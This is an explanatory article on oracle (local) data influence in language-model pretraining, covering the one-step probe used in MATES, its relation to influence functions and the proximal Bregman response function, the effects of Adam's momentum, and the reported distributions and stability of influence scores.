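# Oracle Data Influence in Language Model Pretraining

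## What it means for a document to influence a model

Oracle data influence measures how much a single piece of text helps or harms a language model at one moment of its training. To calculate it, a researcher copies the partly trained model, trains the copy on that text for one step, and compares the copy's error on a chosen task with the original's. Yu, Das and Xiong (2024) named the measure in *MATES*, a paper on choosing training data.

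Interest in the measure comes from the need to select training data. The web holds far more text than developers can train on, and the obvious ways of choosing are unreliable. *DSDM* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) found that picking web text for its resemblance to "high quality" sources did no better than picking at random, and sometimes did worse. An alternative is to score training examples by their effect on a model's behaviour, which researchers call training data attribution, but "effect" can mean several things.

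### How a language model trains

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of building a language model, a neural network with hundreds of millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers run text from a large corpus through the model, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. Giving that token a probability of 0.5 produces a loss of 0.69, while a probability of 0.9 produces a loss of about 0.11, so a lower loss means better prediction.

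Training brings the loss down by small corrections. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a batch of text, computes the gradient and moves every parameter against its slope:

θ_new = θ − η · ∇L(batch, θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, ∇L for the gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

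Language models are usually trained with Adam, a refinement of SGD. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of past gradients and another of their squares, and it steps along the first divided by the square root of the second. These averages make up the optimiser state, and because of them a step on one document depends only partly on that document. With the settings that Engstrom and colleagues used, a new gradient has a weight of one tenth in the first average, and gradients from earlier batches make up the rest.

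In MATES, Yu and colleagues trained models of 410 million and 1 billion parameters for 50,000 steps on C4, a cleaned crawl of English web pages. Each step used 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about half a million tokens. The learning rate rose over the first 2,000 steps and then stayed constant. Before evaluating a model, they trained it for 200 more steps with a falling learning rate. This decay stage makes the evaluation more stable, and because it is short, it also serves as a quick test of selected data.

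A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters at one step of the training run, sometimes with the optimiser state. A researcher can start an experiment from a checkpoint saved at step 20,000 without affecting the main run.

Whether a document helps a model depends on the task. A reference set is a fixed sample of examples from that task, and the reference loss is the model's average loss on them. MATES uses 1,024 examples from LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage from a book. LAMBADA includes only passages whose last word people could guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone, so a model has to use the earlier context. MATES evaluates its final models on nine other tasks, for which the reference loss serves as a proxy. Loss is a better measure here than the share of correct answers because a single training step rarely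 turns a wrong answer into a right one but usually shifts the probabilities a little.

### The probe

A probe is one measurement of oracle data influence. The researcher copies the checkpoint, trains the copy for one step on the document x, computes the reference loss again and discards the copy. Writing R for the reference set and θ′ for the parameters after the step:

oracle data influence of x = L(R, θ) − L(R, θ′)

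Suppose the reference loss is 2.3100 before the step and 2.3096 after it. The influence is +0.0004, which means the document helped. If the loss had instead risen to 2.3103, the influence would be −0.0003.

A positive score means that the document was helpful, but this is a convention and not all papers follow it. Yu and colleagues derive the probe from a formula with the opposite sign, then flip it so that positive scores mark beneficial data. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in their survey of the field, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, also reserve "positive influence" for examples that improve the model. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) use both conventions in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*. Helpful examples get a negative score under their formula for ordinary removal and a positive one under their formula for removal from a single step.

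All documents that a researcher probes at one checkpoint share the same reference loss before the step, so that loss does not affect their ranking, but it does affect whether each score is positive or negative. A model in the middle of pretraining is still improving, and one more step on almost any ordinary text might lower its reference loss. In a related measurement, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, remove the effect of further training by training a given model further on its full training set, once with x and once without, and comparing the results. The probe has no such control, so a small positive score shows that a step on x was better than no step, but not whether x was better than the typical document.

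The score also depends on the training recipe. A higher learning rate makes a larger step, and a copy of the model that starts with the saved optimiser state will move differently from one that starts with an empty state. MATES defines the score without specifying an optimiser and gives one step with Adam as an example.

In discussions of probes, "document" is shorthand for one training sequence, the unit that receives an influence score. Yu and colleagues call these units "data points". Their configuration sets the pretraining sequence length at 1,024 tokens, and they describe cutting each sequence in half because the small network that predicts influence accepts only 512 tokens at a time. How the sequences relate to web pages is less clear. The README of the code release, cxcscmu's *MATES*, mentions only "a tokenized version of the C4 dataset". Engstrom and colleagues, who worked with the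 same corpus, joined all the pages end to end with a marker between them and cut the result every 1,024 tokens, which gave about 217 million sequences. A sequence made this way can begin in the middle of one page and end in the middle of another. If Yu and colleagues did the same, some of their scores belong to a fragment of a page, or to fragments of two unrelated pages together.

### Four questions that sound alike

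A document's influence on a model can be defined by any of four comparisons, and the probe makes only one of them.

Statisticians first measured a data point's influence by removing it. Hammoudeh and Lowd trace the study of influence to work on outliers in linear regression, including Cook's 1977 work and Cook and Weisberg's 1982 book. They illustrate it with a set of points along the line y = 2x and one stray point at x = 5, y = 1.2. A least-squares line fitted without the stray point runs through the others, but a line fitted with it predicts every point badly. The difference between the two fits is the stray point's influence. The general procedure, called leave-one-out retraining, is to train again without one training example and compare the resulting model with the original. This is quick for a regression line, but a language model requires an entire pretraining run per document, and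 more than one if the researcher wants to average out the randomness of training.

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought into modern machine learning a related method that needs less computation than this comparison. If training has reached an optimum, a point from which no small change to the parameters lowers the training loss, then giving x very slightly more weight in that loss shifts the optimum and changes the loss on a test example. An influence function gives the rate of that change without retraining, using gradients and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. In Koh and Liang's test on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, its predictions closely matched the results of actual leave-one-out retraining.

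That classifier was a favourable case because its loss has a well-behaved optimum that training can reach. Pretraining generally stops well short of one. Wang and colleagues also point out that large language models are often trained on their data only once, so the order of the data affects what each document contributes, whereas an influence function gives two identical documents the same score regardless of when they appeared in the run. They therefore use a definition from Hara and colleagues (2019), which they call trajectory-specific leave-one-out. Under this definition, the run is repeated from the same starting parameters with the same batches in the same order, except that x is dropped from the one step that used it. Later steps proceed as before, but from slightly different parameters. The two runs are compared at the end, by which time the effect of dropping x may have grown or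 vanished.

The probe measures the effect of adding x at the current checkpoint, whether or not the model has already been trained on x. It needs no access to earlier parts of the run. Wei and colleagues similarly distinguish how much an example contributed to a model through training from how sensitive the given model is to it.

The answers can differ greatly, even in an ordinary case. Suppose a corpus contains only one page on how tide mills work, and the model trained on it at step 5,000 and has retained the content. Predicting one of the reference passages depends on that knowledge. At step 40,000, a researcher wants to know the page's influence.

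- Adding the page now does almost nothing for the reference loss. The model already predicts the text well, so the page's gradient is small and there is little left to learn from it.
- Retraining without the page makes a clear difference, since the new model never learns about tide mills.
- Dropping the page from step 5,000 and replaying the rest also makes a clear difference, because that was the only step that used it.
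- Upweighting the page at an optimum could give a small or a large number. The page's gradient is small, but the influence function rescales it by the inverse of the curvature, which can enlarge it considerably.

If a second copy of the page appears at step 30,000, dropping the first copy from step 5,000 no longer has much effect, because the model learns the same thing from the second. A model retrained without either copy still doesn't learn about tide mills. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early document on quantum computing, whose effect on the final model shrinks when similar documents follow and persists when few do.

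Conversely, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that text which has contributed little so far may become useful once the model has learned what the text presupposes. They conclude that an estimate for one kind of change to the data cannot be assumed to hold for another, and that the examples with the most influence so far are not necessarily the ones to show the model next. The probe therefore at least makes the right sort of comparison for choosing the next batch of training data, but a score near zero would badly mislead somebody who wants to credit the writer of the tide-mill page.

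### Why the score is called an oracle

In computer science, an oracle is an imagined source of correct answers that a procedure may consult. In MATES, the probe is the oracle for a second, much smaller network, the data influence model. Yu and colleagues probed 80,000 sequences at the first checkpoint and 20,000 at each later one, then trained BERT-base, a language network of 110 million parameters, to predict the measured influence from the text alone. The trained predictor scored the rest of the corpus, and the scores guided the choice of data for the next 10,000 steps. They used a predictor because probing everything directly would have required a separate training step and evaluation for every sequence in the corpus. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) give the same reason in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, where they extend the probe to pairs of texts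 by training the copy on one text and then on another before measuring the loss again.

The score is therefore an oracle for the predictor, in that it is the measured value the predictor is meant to reproduce. It does not measure the document's effect on the finished model. The probe takes a training step on x alone, whereas in the MATES runs x would share the step with 511 other sequences, and thousands more steps might follow. In their limitations, Yu and colleagues describe pretraining as the long-term, combined effect of many batches and say that their method treats each data point as independent.

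The terminology also varies. MATES uses "oracle data influence" for both the one-step measurement and the upweighting formula from which it is derived, although only the measurement supplies the labels. Other papers call the same one-step quantity "local data influence", including *Montessori-Instruct* (2024), on generating training data for a student model, and *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution* (2024). The latter credits one-step scores to Pruthi and colleagues (2020) and Iter and colleagues (2023) as well as to MATES, so MATES is the source of the term "oracle" more than of the idea. "Local" is arguably the better word, since it implies nothing beyond the step that the researcher ran.

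## Theory: how one training step relates to influence functions

Yu and colleagues derive the probe from the influence function, but the two can rank documents in opposite orders. The main difference between the formulas is that only the influence function includes the inverse Hessian.

### Deriving the influence function

Suppose training minimises J(θ), the average loss over n documents, and reaches the minimum θ*. Giving document x a small extra weight ε changes the quantity to minimise to J(θ) + ε · L(x, θ), and the minimum moves to a new point θ*(ε). The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

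∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε · ∇L(x, θ*(ε)) = 0

The implicit function theorem, a standard result of calculus, guarantees that θ*(ε) moves smoothly as ε changes. It requires the loss to be twice continuously differentiable and its Hessian H to be positive definite at θ*, which means that the loss curves upward in every direction. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, set out the next step, which is to differentiate the condition with respect to ε. At ε = 0 this gives

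H · dθ*/dε + ∇L(x, θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ*)

Write g for the document's gradient and r for the gradient of the reference loss. By the chain rule, the reference loss changes at the rate −r · H⁻¹g as the weight on x grows. Flipping the sign, so that positive means helpful, gives

influence function of x = r · H⁻¹g

With a single parameter, H is a number h, and the minimum moves by εg/h. The same document therefore moves the minimum a long way where the loss is nearly flat and hardly at all where it is steeply curved. Setting ε to −1/n estimates the effect of removing x.

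Neural networks violate the assumptions behind influence functions. *Steering by Influence* (2026), a paper on steering models through their internal activations, notes that large networks have many optima and that training usually stops at a point that is not one of them. The Hessian at that point can be singular, and so not invertible, or have directions of negative curvature. Negative curvature reverses the sign of a score, so if the curvature along some parameter is −0.1, a document whose gradient agrees with the reference gradient along that parameter gets a negative influence.

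The usual fix is to add a damping term, which changes H to H + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number, and to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. This approximation has no negative curvature when the loss is convex in the model's outputs, as the standard language-modelling loss is. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses this damped Gauss-Newton form. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters also has 10¹⁸ entries, so in practice researchers approximate the product H⁻¹g without building the matrix.

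### From the formula to the probe

Yu and colleagues start from the influence function and work back to a difference between two losses. Adding x to a training set of n documents corresponds to ε = 1/n, so the minimum moves by about

θ*(1/n) − θ* ≈ −(1/n) · H⁻¹g

They use this relation to replace H⁻¹g with a change in parameters. The reference gradient multiplied by a small change in parameters is approximately a change in reference loss, so in the helpful-is-positive convention

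r · H⁻¹g ≈ n · [L(R, θ*) − L(R, θ*(1/n))]

The factor n is the same for every document, so dropping it doesn't change the ranking. The argument so far holds for a model at an optimum. The inverse Hessian no longer appears explicitly, but it still determines θ*(1/n), the parameters that training would reach if it converged again with x included.

The next step is the weak one. Yu and colleagues replace θ* with the current checkpoint θ, and θ*(1/n) with θ′, the parameters after one ordinary optimiser step on x. This gives the probe, L(R, θ) − L(R, θ′). But moving from θ* to θ*(1/n) takes a Newton step, which multiplies the document's gradient by the inverse Hessian, whereas an SGD step multiplies it by the learning rate. If the loss curved equally in all directions, the inverse Hessian would act as a single number, and the substitution would only rescale the scores. When the curvature is unequal,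 the substitution can also change their order.

Yu and colleagues justify using a partly trained model by appealing to damping, which keeps the formula meaningful away from an optimum. Damping makes the matrix invertible, but it doesn't turn a Newton step into a gradient step unless λ is large enough to dominate the curvature.

The probe's justification doesn't depend on this derivation. Yu and colleagues start from a different objective, which is to choose the batch that gives the lowest reference loss after the model trains on it. For a batch of one document, the probe computes exactly this objective, so it is directly justified as a measure of the next step. However, it can't be interpreted as describing where training ends up, as the influence function can.

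### What a step of SGD measures

Under SGD, the step on x is θ′ = θ − ηg. Expanding the reference loss around θ gives

oracle data influence ≈ η · (r · g) − ½η² · (g · H_R g)

The first term, the learning rate times the gradient product, is positive when the direction that lowers the document's loss also lowers the reference loss. The second term corrects for curvature. If the reference loss curves upward along the document's gradient, its downward slope flattens as the model moves, so the step lowers the reference loss by less than the first term alone. H_R is the Hessian of the reference loss, while the influence function contains the Hessian of the training loss.

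The correction grows with the square of the document's gradient, so it penalises documents with large gradients. A probe exaggerates this penalty compared with real training, because in a batch of 512 sequences each gradient has a weight of 1/512, which divides the first term by 512 but the second by 512². *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) applies the same expansion to a partly chosen batch, where another term penalises overlap with the documents already in it.

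Wei and colleagues derive both the gradient product and the influence function from one problem. They approximate the training loss near a given model and add a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance the parameters move. If the approximation includes only the slope of the loss, the resulting score is (1/λ) · (r · g), so 1/λ acts as a learning rate. If it also includes the curvature, the score contains the inverse of H + λI.

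For a model that has not converged, their second formula replaces g with g + ∇²L(x, θ) · Δθ, where Δθ is the distance that further training would move the model anyway. The sum approximates the document's gradient at the point the model is heading towards. Earlier methods leave out the added term because Δθ is small near convergence, but that reason does not apply to a model in the middle of pretraining. Wei and colleagues compared the formulas with actual further training and found that gradient products did best at first but then became less accurate. Influence functions were steadier but never as accurate as gradient products at their best.

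### A worked example

Consider a model with two parameters. The reference gradient is (1, 1), so decreasing either parameter initially lowers the reference loss at the same rate. The training loss and the reference loss both have Hessian diag(10, 0.1), so they curve sharply along the first parameter and only slightly along the second. Document A has gradient (1, 0) and document B has gradient (0, 0.5). The learning rate is 0.01.

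For A, the probe gives 0.01 × 1 − ½ × 0.0001 × 10 = 0.0095. For B, the correction is about a millionth, so the result is 0.0050. The influence function divides by the curvature instead, which gives 1/10 = 0.1 for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B.

| Score | Document A | Document B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD probe | 0.0095 | 0.0050 | A |
| Influence function, no damping | 0.1 | 5 | B |
| Influence function, damping 1 | 0.09 | 0.45 | B |
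| Influence function, damping 100 | 0.0091 | 0.0050 | A |

Only the order within a row is meaningful, since the rows have different scales. Document A is better for the next step, but B has a larger effect on where training converges because the training loss barely changes as the flat parameter moves.

Damping of 1 reduces B's lead from a factor of 50 to a factor of 5, and damping above 9.8 puts A first. At damping of 100, the inverse of the learning rate, the influence function nearly reproduces the probe, so an SGD step is close to an influence function with very heavy damping. Bae and colleagues set the damping λ to 0.001 or 0.01 in their experiments, which would leave B far ahead in this example.

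The learning rate also affects the probe's ranking. Above about 0.1, the curvature correction makes the probe rank B above A. Above 0.2, the step on A overshoots and the probe scores A as harmful, although A's gradient agrees with the reference gradient.

Repeated steps connect the two measures. Suppose the model starts at an optimum and runs gradient descent with the extra weight on x left in place. After T steps, the accumulated effect per unit of weight is

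r · η[I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + … + (I − ηH)^(T−1)]g

With a small enough learning rate and a positive definite Hessian, this sum approaches r · H⁻¹g as T grows. LiSSA, an algorithm for approximating influence functions, adds up a series of this kind. To first order, an SGD probe corresponds to the first term alone. In the example, A leads for the first 16 steps and B leads from the 17th. A's score takes 44 steps to come within one percent of its final value, while B's takes about 4,600.

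### What Adam changes

The plain gradient product does not describe a step of Adam. Let m and v be Adam's running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and let β, commonly 0.9, be the weight on the old value of m. Ignoring some small corrections, and treating v as fixed, a step on x gives

oracle data influence ≈ ηβ · r · (m/√v) + η(1 − β) · r · (g/√v)

where the division applies to each parameter separately. The second part is a gradient product that gives more weight to parameters with small past gradients. Fan and colleagues use a rescaled product of this kind to score documents under AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. They note that it favours documents with large gradients along parameters that are rarely active.

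Adam's rescaling moves the probe part of the way towards the influence function. Wang and colleagues approximate the Hessian with products of gradients, so the diagonal of their approximation consists of squared gradients. Adam keeps an average of these squared gradients and divides by its square root, whereas an influence function divides by the curvature. If v in the worked example were proportional to the curvature, with values of 10 and 0.1, the rescaled products would be 0.32 for A and 1.58 for B. B would lead by a factor of 5, compared with 50 under the undamped influence function. Under plain SGD, A leads by a factor of about 2.

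The first part of the formula is the movement due to stored momentum. It does not contain g, so it is the same for every document probed at that checkpoint. We can return to the example with m = (0.2, 0.2), v = (1, 1) and β = 0.9, and add a document C with gradient (−1, 0), which SGD would score as harmful. Momentum alone contributes 0.0036 to each score. To first order, the scores are 0.0046 for A, 0.0041 for B and 0.0026 for C, so all three documents appear helpful. With m = (−0.2, −0.2), the scores become −0.0026, −0.0031 and −0.0046, so all three appear harmful, but their order is the same.

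The share of documents with positive scores can therefore depend on recent training as well as on the documents. Yu and colleagues found that this share was more than 20 percentage points higher with LAMBADA as the reference task than with the other tasks they tried. They suggest that predicting a missing word resembles the pretraining objective more closely than answering questions or following instructions does. That may be right, but if their probes started from stored momentum, the resemblance could have raised all documents' scores together without making any particular document more useful.

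Subtracting a baseline from every score would separate the two effects. One option is the change in reference loss after an optimiser step with a gradient of zero, where only momentum and any weight decay move the model. In the example, this baseline is 0.0036, which leaves scores of 0.0010, 0.0005 and −0.0010. Another option is the average score of all probed documents, which would show whether a document is better than a typical one. Neither baseline changes the ranking.

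The zero-gradient baseline is only approximate because the document also changes v. A gradient from one sequence is much noisier than an average over 512. If noise dominates, its squared entries are about 512 times the values stored in v. Giving the new gradient a weight of 0.001 in the average would raise v by about half, and a weight of 0.05 would multiply it by about 27. A larger v shrinks the whole step, including the part due to momentum, by an amount that differs between documents.

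Starting the copy with an empty optimiser state removes the momentum but causes a different distortion. On its first step, Adam divides each gradient by its own magnitude, so every parameter with a non-zero gradient moves by almost exactly the learning rate, and only the gradient's sign affects the update. A and B then tie at 0.01 to first order, and the curvature correction puts B slightly ahead, at 0.0100 against 0.0095 for A.

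Other optimisers can give documents almost identical scores. Lion mixes stored momentum with the new gradient and uses only the sign of each entry in the result. When momentum is large enough to fix nearly all the signs in advance, a new document can hardly alter the step. Fan and colleagues prove that the spread of scores then shrinks exponentially as momentum becomes more dominant.

### What happens in later steps

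Wang and colleagues give a formula for how much the final reference loss would rise if x were missing from step s of an SGD run with T steps:

effect ≈ η_s · r_T · (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) g_s

Here g_s is the document's gradient when the model trained on it, r_T is the reference gradient of the final model, and H_k is the Hessian of the batch at step k. The factors in brackets come from following a small difference between two runs. If their parameters differ by δ before step k, their batch gradients differ by about H_kδ, so after the step the parameters differ by about (I − η_kH_k)δ. Repeating this for every later step gives the product.

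If x is used in the last step, there are no later factors, and the formula reduces to the learning rate times the gradient product, which is the first-order value of an SGD probe. A probe at an earlier checkpoint omits the later factors and uses the current model's reference gradient instead of the final model's.

The omission can reverse a ranking within a few steps. If training continues in the worked example with the Hessian, reference gradient and learning rate fixed, each later step multiplies A's effect by 0.9 and B's by 0.999. B's effect is larger after seven steps, and after 100 steps it is still 0.0045, while A's is about 0.0000003. Later steps quickly shrink a change in a parameter with high curvature but barely shrink one in a parameter with low curvature. If the curvature is negative, the factor is larger than one and the effect grows.

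Wang and colleagues also show which documents produce the correction. Under their approximation of the Hessian, the lasting effect of x equals its immediate effect minus a weighted sum of the lasting effects of later documents. Each later document's weight is the product of its gradient and the gradient of x, so a second page on tide mills would cancel much of the first one's effect.

If the model trained on x at every step, with the same gradient and Hessian each time, the single-step effects would add up to the series from the worked example, which gives the influence function. Wang and colleagues likewise find that the influence function approximates the expected effect across training runs only under such conditions, which real runs almost never meet.

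In a small direct test, they trained a simple network on handwritten digits for three epochs (passes through the data), then retrained it with individual examples removed from the last epoch or from all three. The trajectory formula ranked the examples much as retraining did, while the influence function's ranking was only weakly related to the retraining results. They then applied the method to a 410-million-parameter language model trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. The estimated influence on the final model was very high for the first batches, then low for a long stretch, and rose gradually towards the end. They attribute the low stretch to later training on similar text. By this estimate, probes from that stretch would measure immediate effects that mostly fade by the end of training.

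The formula assumes SGD, and Wang and colleagues state that it does not extend directly to Adam because of Adam's normalisation. They prove a bound on the formula's error that does not grow with the length of the run, but the proof requires a learning rate that shrinks during training and is smaller for longer runs, whereas MATES uses a mostly constant rate. Even under the theorem's assumptions, a single document's effect shrinks as the run gets longer while the bound stays the same, so for a long run the bound can exceed the effect.

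### What influence functions approximate in neural networks

Bae and colleagues investigated why influence functions so often disagree with retraining. They concluded that the calculations are usually accurate but answer a different question, which they define through the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Starting from the current parameters θ_s, whether or not training has converged, the PBRF finds the parameters that minimise

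(change in outputs on the training data) + ε · L(x, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ_s‖²

This version adds weight to x, and a negative ε reduces that weight. The first term is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from their current values, on a scale set by the loss function. For language models, minimising it amounts to training the model with its own current predictions as targets. The last term keeps the parameters close to their starting values.

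At ε = 0, the current parameters already minimise this expression, because any movement would increase the first or last term. The implicit function theorem therefore applies even if the model has not finished training. To first order in ε, the change in the minimiser is given by the damped Gauss-Newton influence function, so the damping and the modified Hessian are part of the exact derivative for this new problem.

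Without the first term of the PBRF objective, the minimum lies at approximately θ_s − (ε/λ)g, which is an SGD step with learning rate ε/λ. An influence function therefore describes learning from x while holding the model's other predictions roughly in place, a constraint that an SGD probe lacks. *Steering by Influence* similarly describes the curvature correction as favouring specific effects over directions that disturb the model broadly. In the worked example, A loses its lead because the steep parameter strongly affects the training loss.

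To locate the disagreement with retraining, Bae and colleagues divided it into five parts:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original starting point and continuing from the trained model.
- The proximity gap comes from the damping term, which keeps the parameters near their current values.
- The non-convergence gap arises because continued training improves an unfinished model whether or not x is present.
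- The linearisation error comes from using a first-order formula for the response.
- The solver error comes from approximating the product with the inverse Hessian.

The first three parts are gaps between retraining and the PBRF, and only the last two are errors in estimating the PBRF. For logistic regression, a simple model that meets the classical assumptions, all five were close to zero. For a two-layer Transformer language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a small text dataset, the parts were 57.9, 30.8, 61.7, 5.0 and 3.3 in the order listed, measured as distances between the networks' outputs. The first three make up about 95% of the sum.

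They also compared rankings, using five image classifiers trained on handwritten digits. The Spearman correlation of influence functions with retraining from scratch ranged from −0.08 to 0.12, with continued training from −0.51 to 0.58, and with the PBRF from 0.52 to 0.99. Each experiment removed only 20 examples, so the individual figures are rough, but the contrast is large. This comparison did not include the language model, so the evidence for it comes from the output distances.

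The reinterpretation has since become common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original influence function performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a classical remedy. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) evaluates its estimates of group influence against the PBRF rather than retraining.

Bae and colleagues also tried a correction like Wei and colleagues', which subtracts the effect of further training on the full dataset. This raised the Spearman correlation with influence functions from −0.14 to 0.53 on handwritten digits and from 0.24 to 0.52 on a similar set of clothing images. The PBRF still correlated better with them, at 0.81 and 0.88.

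## Direct measurement: training on one document at a time

A full MATES pretraining run includes 160,000 probes, enough to show how influence scores are distributed and to guide the choice of data. When Yu and colleagues measured influence on LAMBADA, slightly more than half of the documents had harmful scores. When they used other reference tasks, up to 85% of documents had harmful scores.

### The MATES protocol

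Both models in MATES use the architecture of Pythia, a family of openly released language models. Yu and colleagues trained each model from random parameters for 10,000 steps on randomly chosen C4 text, then began probing. In each round, they held a sample of C4 sequences out of the training pool and probed each one from the same checkpoint. They computed the reference loss only on the last word of each LAMBADA passage.

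The first round uses 80,000 probes. Each later round uses only 20,000, because the network that predicts the scores has already been trained and just needs an update. The total of 160,000 implies four later rounds, the last presumably at step 50,000, just before the decay stage.

Yu and colleagues do not say whether the copy includes Adam's running averages, and they give no separate learning rate for the probes (the main run's constant rate is 0.001). Anyone reproducing the scores has to decide both, because they affect the size of the scores and the share that are positive.

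### What the scores look like

Yu and colleagues plotted the scores for the 410-million-parameter model at step 50,000 using four reference sets. Besides LAMBADA, they used ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, in two formats. In one, the model picks a letter from A to D, and in the other it writes out the answer. The fourth set came from FLAN, a large collection of varied tasks phrased as instructions.

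| Reference set | Standard deviation of scores | Helpful documents | Harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 0.114 | 46% | 54% |
| ARC-Easy, written answer | 0.085 | 28% | 72% |
| ARC-Easy, multiple choice | 0.068 | 15% | 85% |
| FLAN | 0.110 | 18% | 82% |

The share of helpful documents is 18 percentage points higher for LAMBADA than for ARC-Easy with written answers, slightly less than the 20 points Yu and colleagues state. They argue that more documents help when the reference task resembles text prediction. The best evidence for this is the comparison between the two ARC-Easy formats, which draw on the same dataset, because the share of helpful documents is nearly twice as high with written answers.

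The FLAN scores are spread almost as widely as the LAMBADA scores, but far fewer are positive. If the scores follow a bell curve, the figures in the table imply an average of about −0.01 for LAMBADA, −0.05 and −0.07 for the two ARC-Easy formats, and −0.10 for FLAN. The average effect of a training step on loss therefore varies considerably between reference sets. A reference set can still be suitable for selection when few documents are helpful, because the low share doesn't affect how the documents rank.

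The scores are also surprisingly large. If they are raw differences in loss, as the definition implies, a difference of one standard deviation on LAMBADA corresponds to a change of about 12% in the typical probability of the correct word. For comparison, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8, so even if 50,000 training steps brought that to zero, the average step would reduce it by only 0.0002. A probe evidently changes the model far more than an ordinary training step.

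This probably explains some of the harmful scores, because a long step along the noisy gradient of a single sequence can raise the reference loss even if the text is good. "Harmful" means only that this particular step raised the loss, so it doesn't follow that 54% of C4 is bad training data.

The selection rule in MATES doesn't depend on the sign of a document's score either. MATES samples 20% of the data, and documents with higher scores are more likely to be selected. When FLAN is the reference, only 18% of documents have positive scores, so even perfectly selecting the top 20% would include some documents with negative scores.

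### The choice of LAMBADA

Yu and colleagues followed Engstrom and colleagues in using LAMBADA, and they checked whether it tracks general ability. Across model checkpoints, they compared accuracy on individual tasks with average accuracy on their nine evaluation tasks. LAMBADA accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.877 with that average, compared with 0.399 for ARC-Easy and 0.284 for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. LAMBADA had the highest correlation of the three even though it is the only one not included in the average.

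The comparison is less decisive than it looks. Across the plotted checkpoints, LAMBADA accuracy varies by roughly ten percentage points, but ARC-Easy and PIQA accuracy each vary by only about two, with standard errors of around one point, so sampling noise alone could weaken their correlations. Also, any two abilities that improve over a training run will be correlated across its checkpoints, even if they improve because of different documents. The correlation supports using LAMBADA to gauge overall progress, but it doesn't establish whether the documents that help most on LAMBADA also help most on other tasks.

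Yu and colleagues tested that more directly in a short experiment. They took the 410-million-parameter model at step 50,000, probed documents with each reference set, and sampled 20% of the documents, weighting them by their probe scores. They then ran the decay stage on each selection. The table gives the resulting accuracy on ARC-Easy, on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), on HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and on all nine tasks.

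| Reference set | ARC-Easy | BoolQ | HellaSwag | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 42.2 | 59.1 | 41.9 | 45.9 |
| ARC-Easy, written answer | 43.0 | 58.5 | 40.7 | 45.8 |
| ARC-Easy, multiple choice | 42.4 | 58.0 | 41.1 | 45.5 |
| FLAN | 45.1 | 56.2 | 40.5 | 46.0 |

The averages lie within half a point of one another. If the nine tasks are treated as independent, their combined standard errors give each average an uncertainty of about 0.45 points, so the experiment can't establish which reference set is best overall. It also has no control with randomly chosen data, so it doesn't show how much any of the four selections improved on random selection.

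Scores on individual tasks differ more. Using FLAN instead of LAMBADA as the reference set raised the ARC-Easy score by 2.9 points and lowered the BoolQ score by 2.9. FLAN also gave a higher ARC-Easy score than ARC-Easy's own training questions did, so selecting data with a reference set that matches the target task doesn't necessarily give the best result on that task. Yu and colleagues note in their conference slides that different reference tasks may strengthen different abilities.

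A researcher who tracked only the LAMBADA loss would miss such a trade-off. When LAMBADA is the reference, a document on chemistry or programming can score well only if it helps the model predict the last word of a passage from a novel.

### How preferences change during training

Scores from one checkpoint are a poor guide to scores at another. For the 1-billion-parameter model, Yu and colleagues report these correlations between influence scores at different training steps:

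| | Step 20,000 | Step 30,000 | Step 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10,000 | 0.413 | 0.505 | 0.317 |
| Step 20,000 | | 0.522 | 0.389 |
| Step 30,000 | | | 0.623 |

The correlation between scores at neighbouring checkpoints rises during training, from 0.413 to 0.522 to 0.623, which suggests that the scores are stabilising. The change isn't steady, though, because scores at step 10,000 correlate more strongly with those at step 30,000 than with those at step 20,000.

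Noise in the probes is unlikely to be the main cause of these low figures. When Yu and colleagues measured influence at a single checkpoint with batches of 16 documents instead of one, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.898. Comparing two checkpoints a few hundred steps apart would be more informative, because a model training at a constant learning rate moves about randomly even when it learns little. Yu and colleagues have indirect evidence on shorter intervals. Between steps 40,000 and 50,000, they refreshed the selection every 5,000 or 2,500 steps instead of every 10,000. Accuracy hardly changed, and they infer that documents' influence may not change dramatically within 5,000 steps.

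They illustrate the longer-term change with four documents, ranked by influence among 80,000 sampled sequences:

| Document | High rank | Rank at another checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A blog's retelling of a biblical story | 1st at step 10,000 | 6,377th at step 20,000 |
| A Wikipedia passage on a college football player | 2nd at step 20,000 | 22,999th at step 30,000 |
| A text on critical thinking in European universities | 4th at step 30,000 | 453rd at step 40,000 |
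| A web page about telescopic forklift training | 2nd at step 40,000 | 5,955th at step 10,000 |

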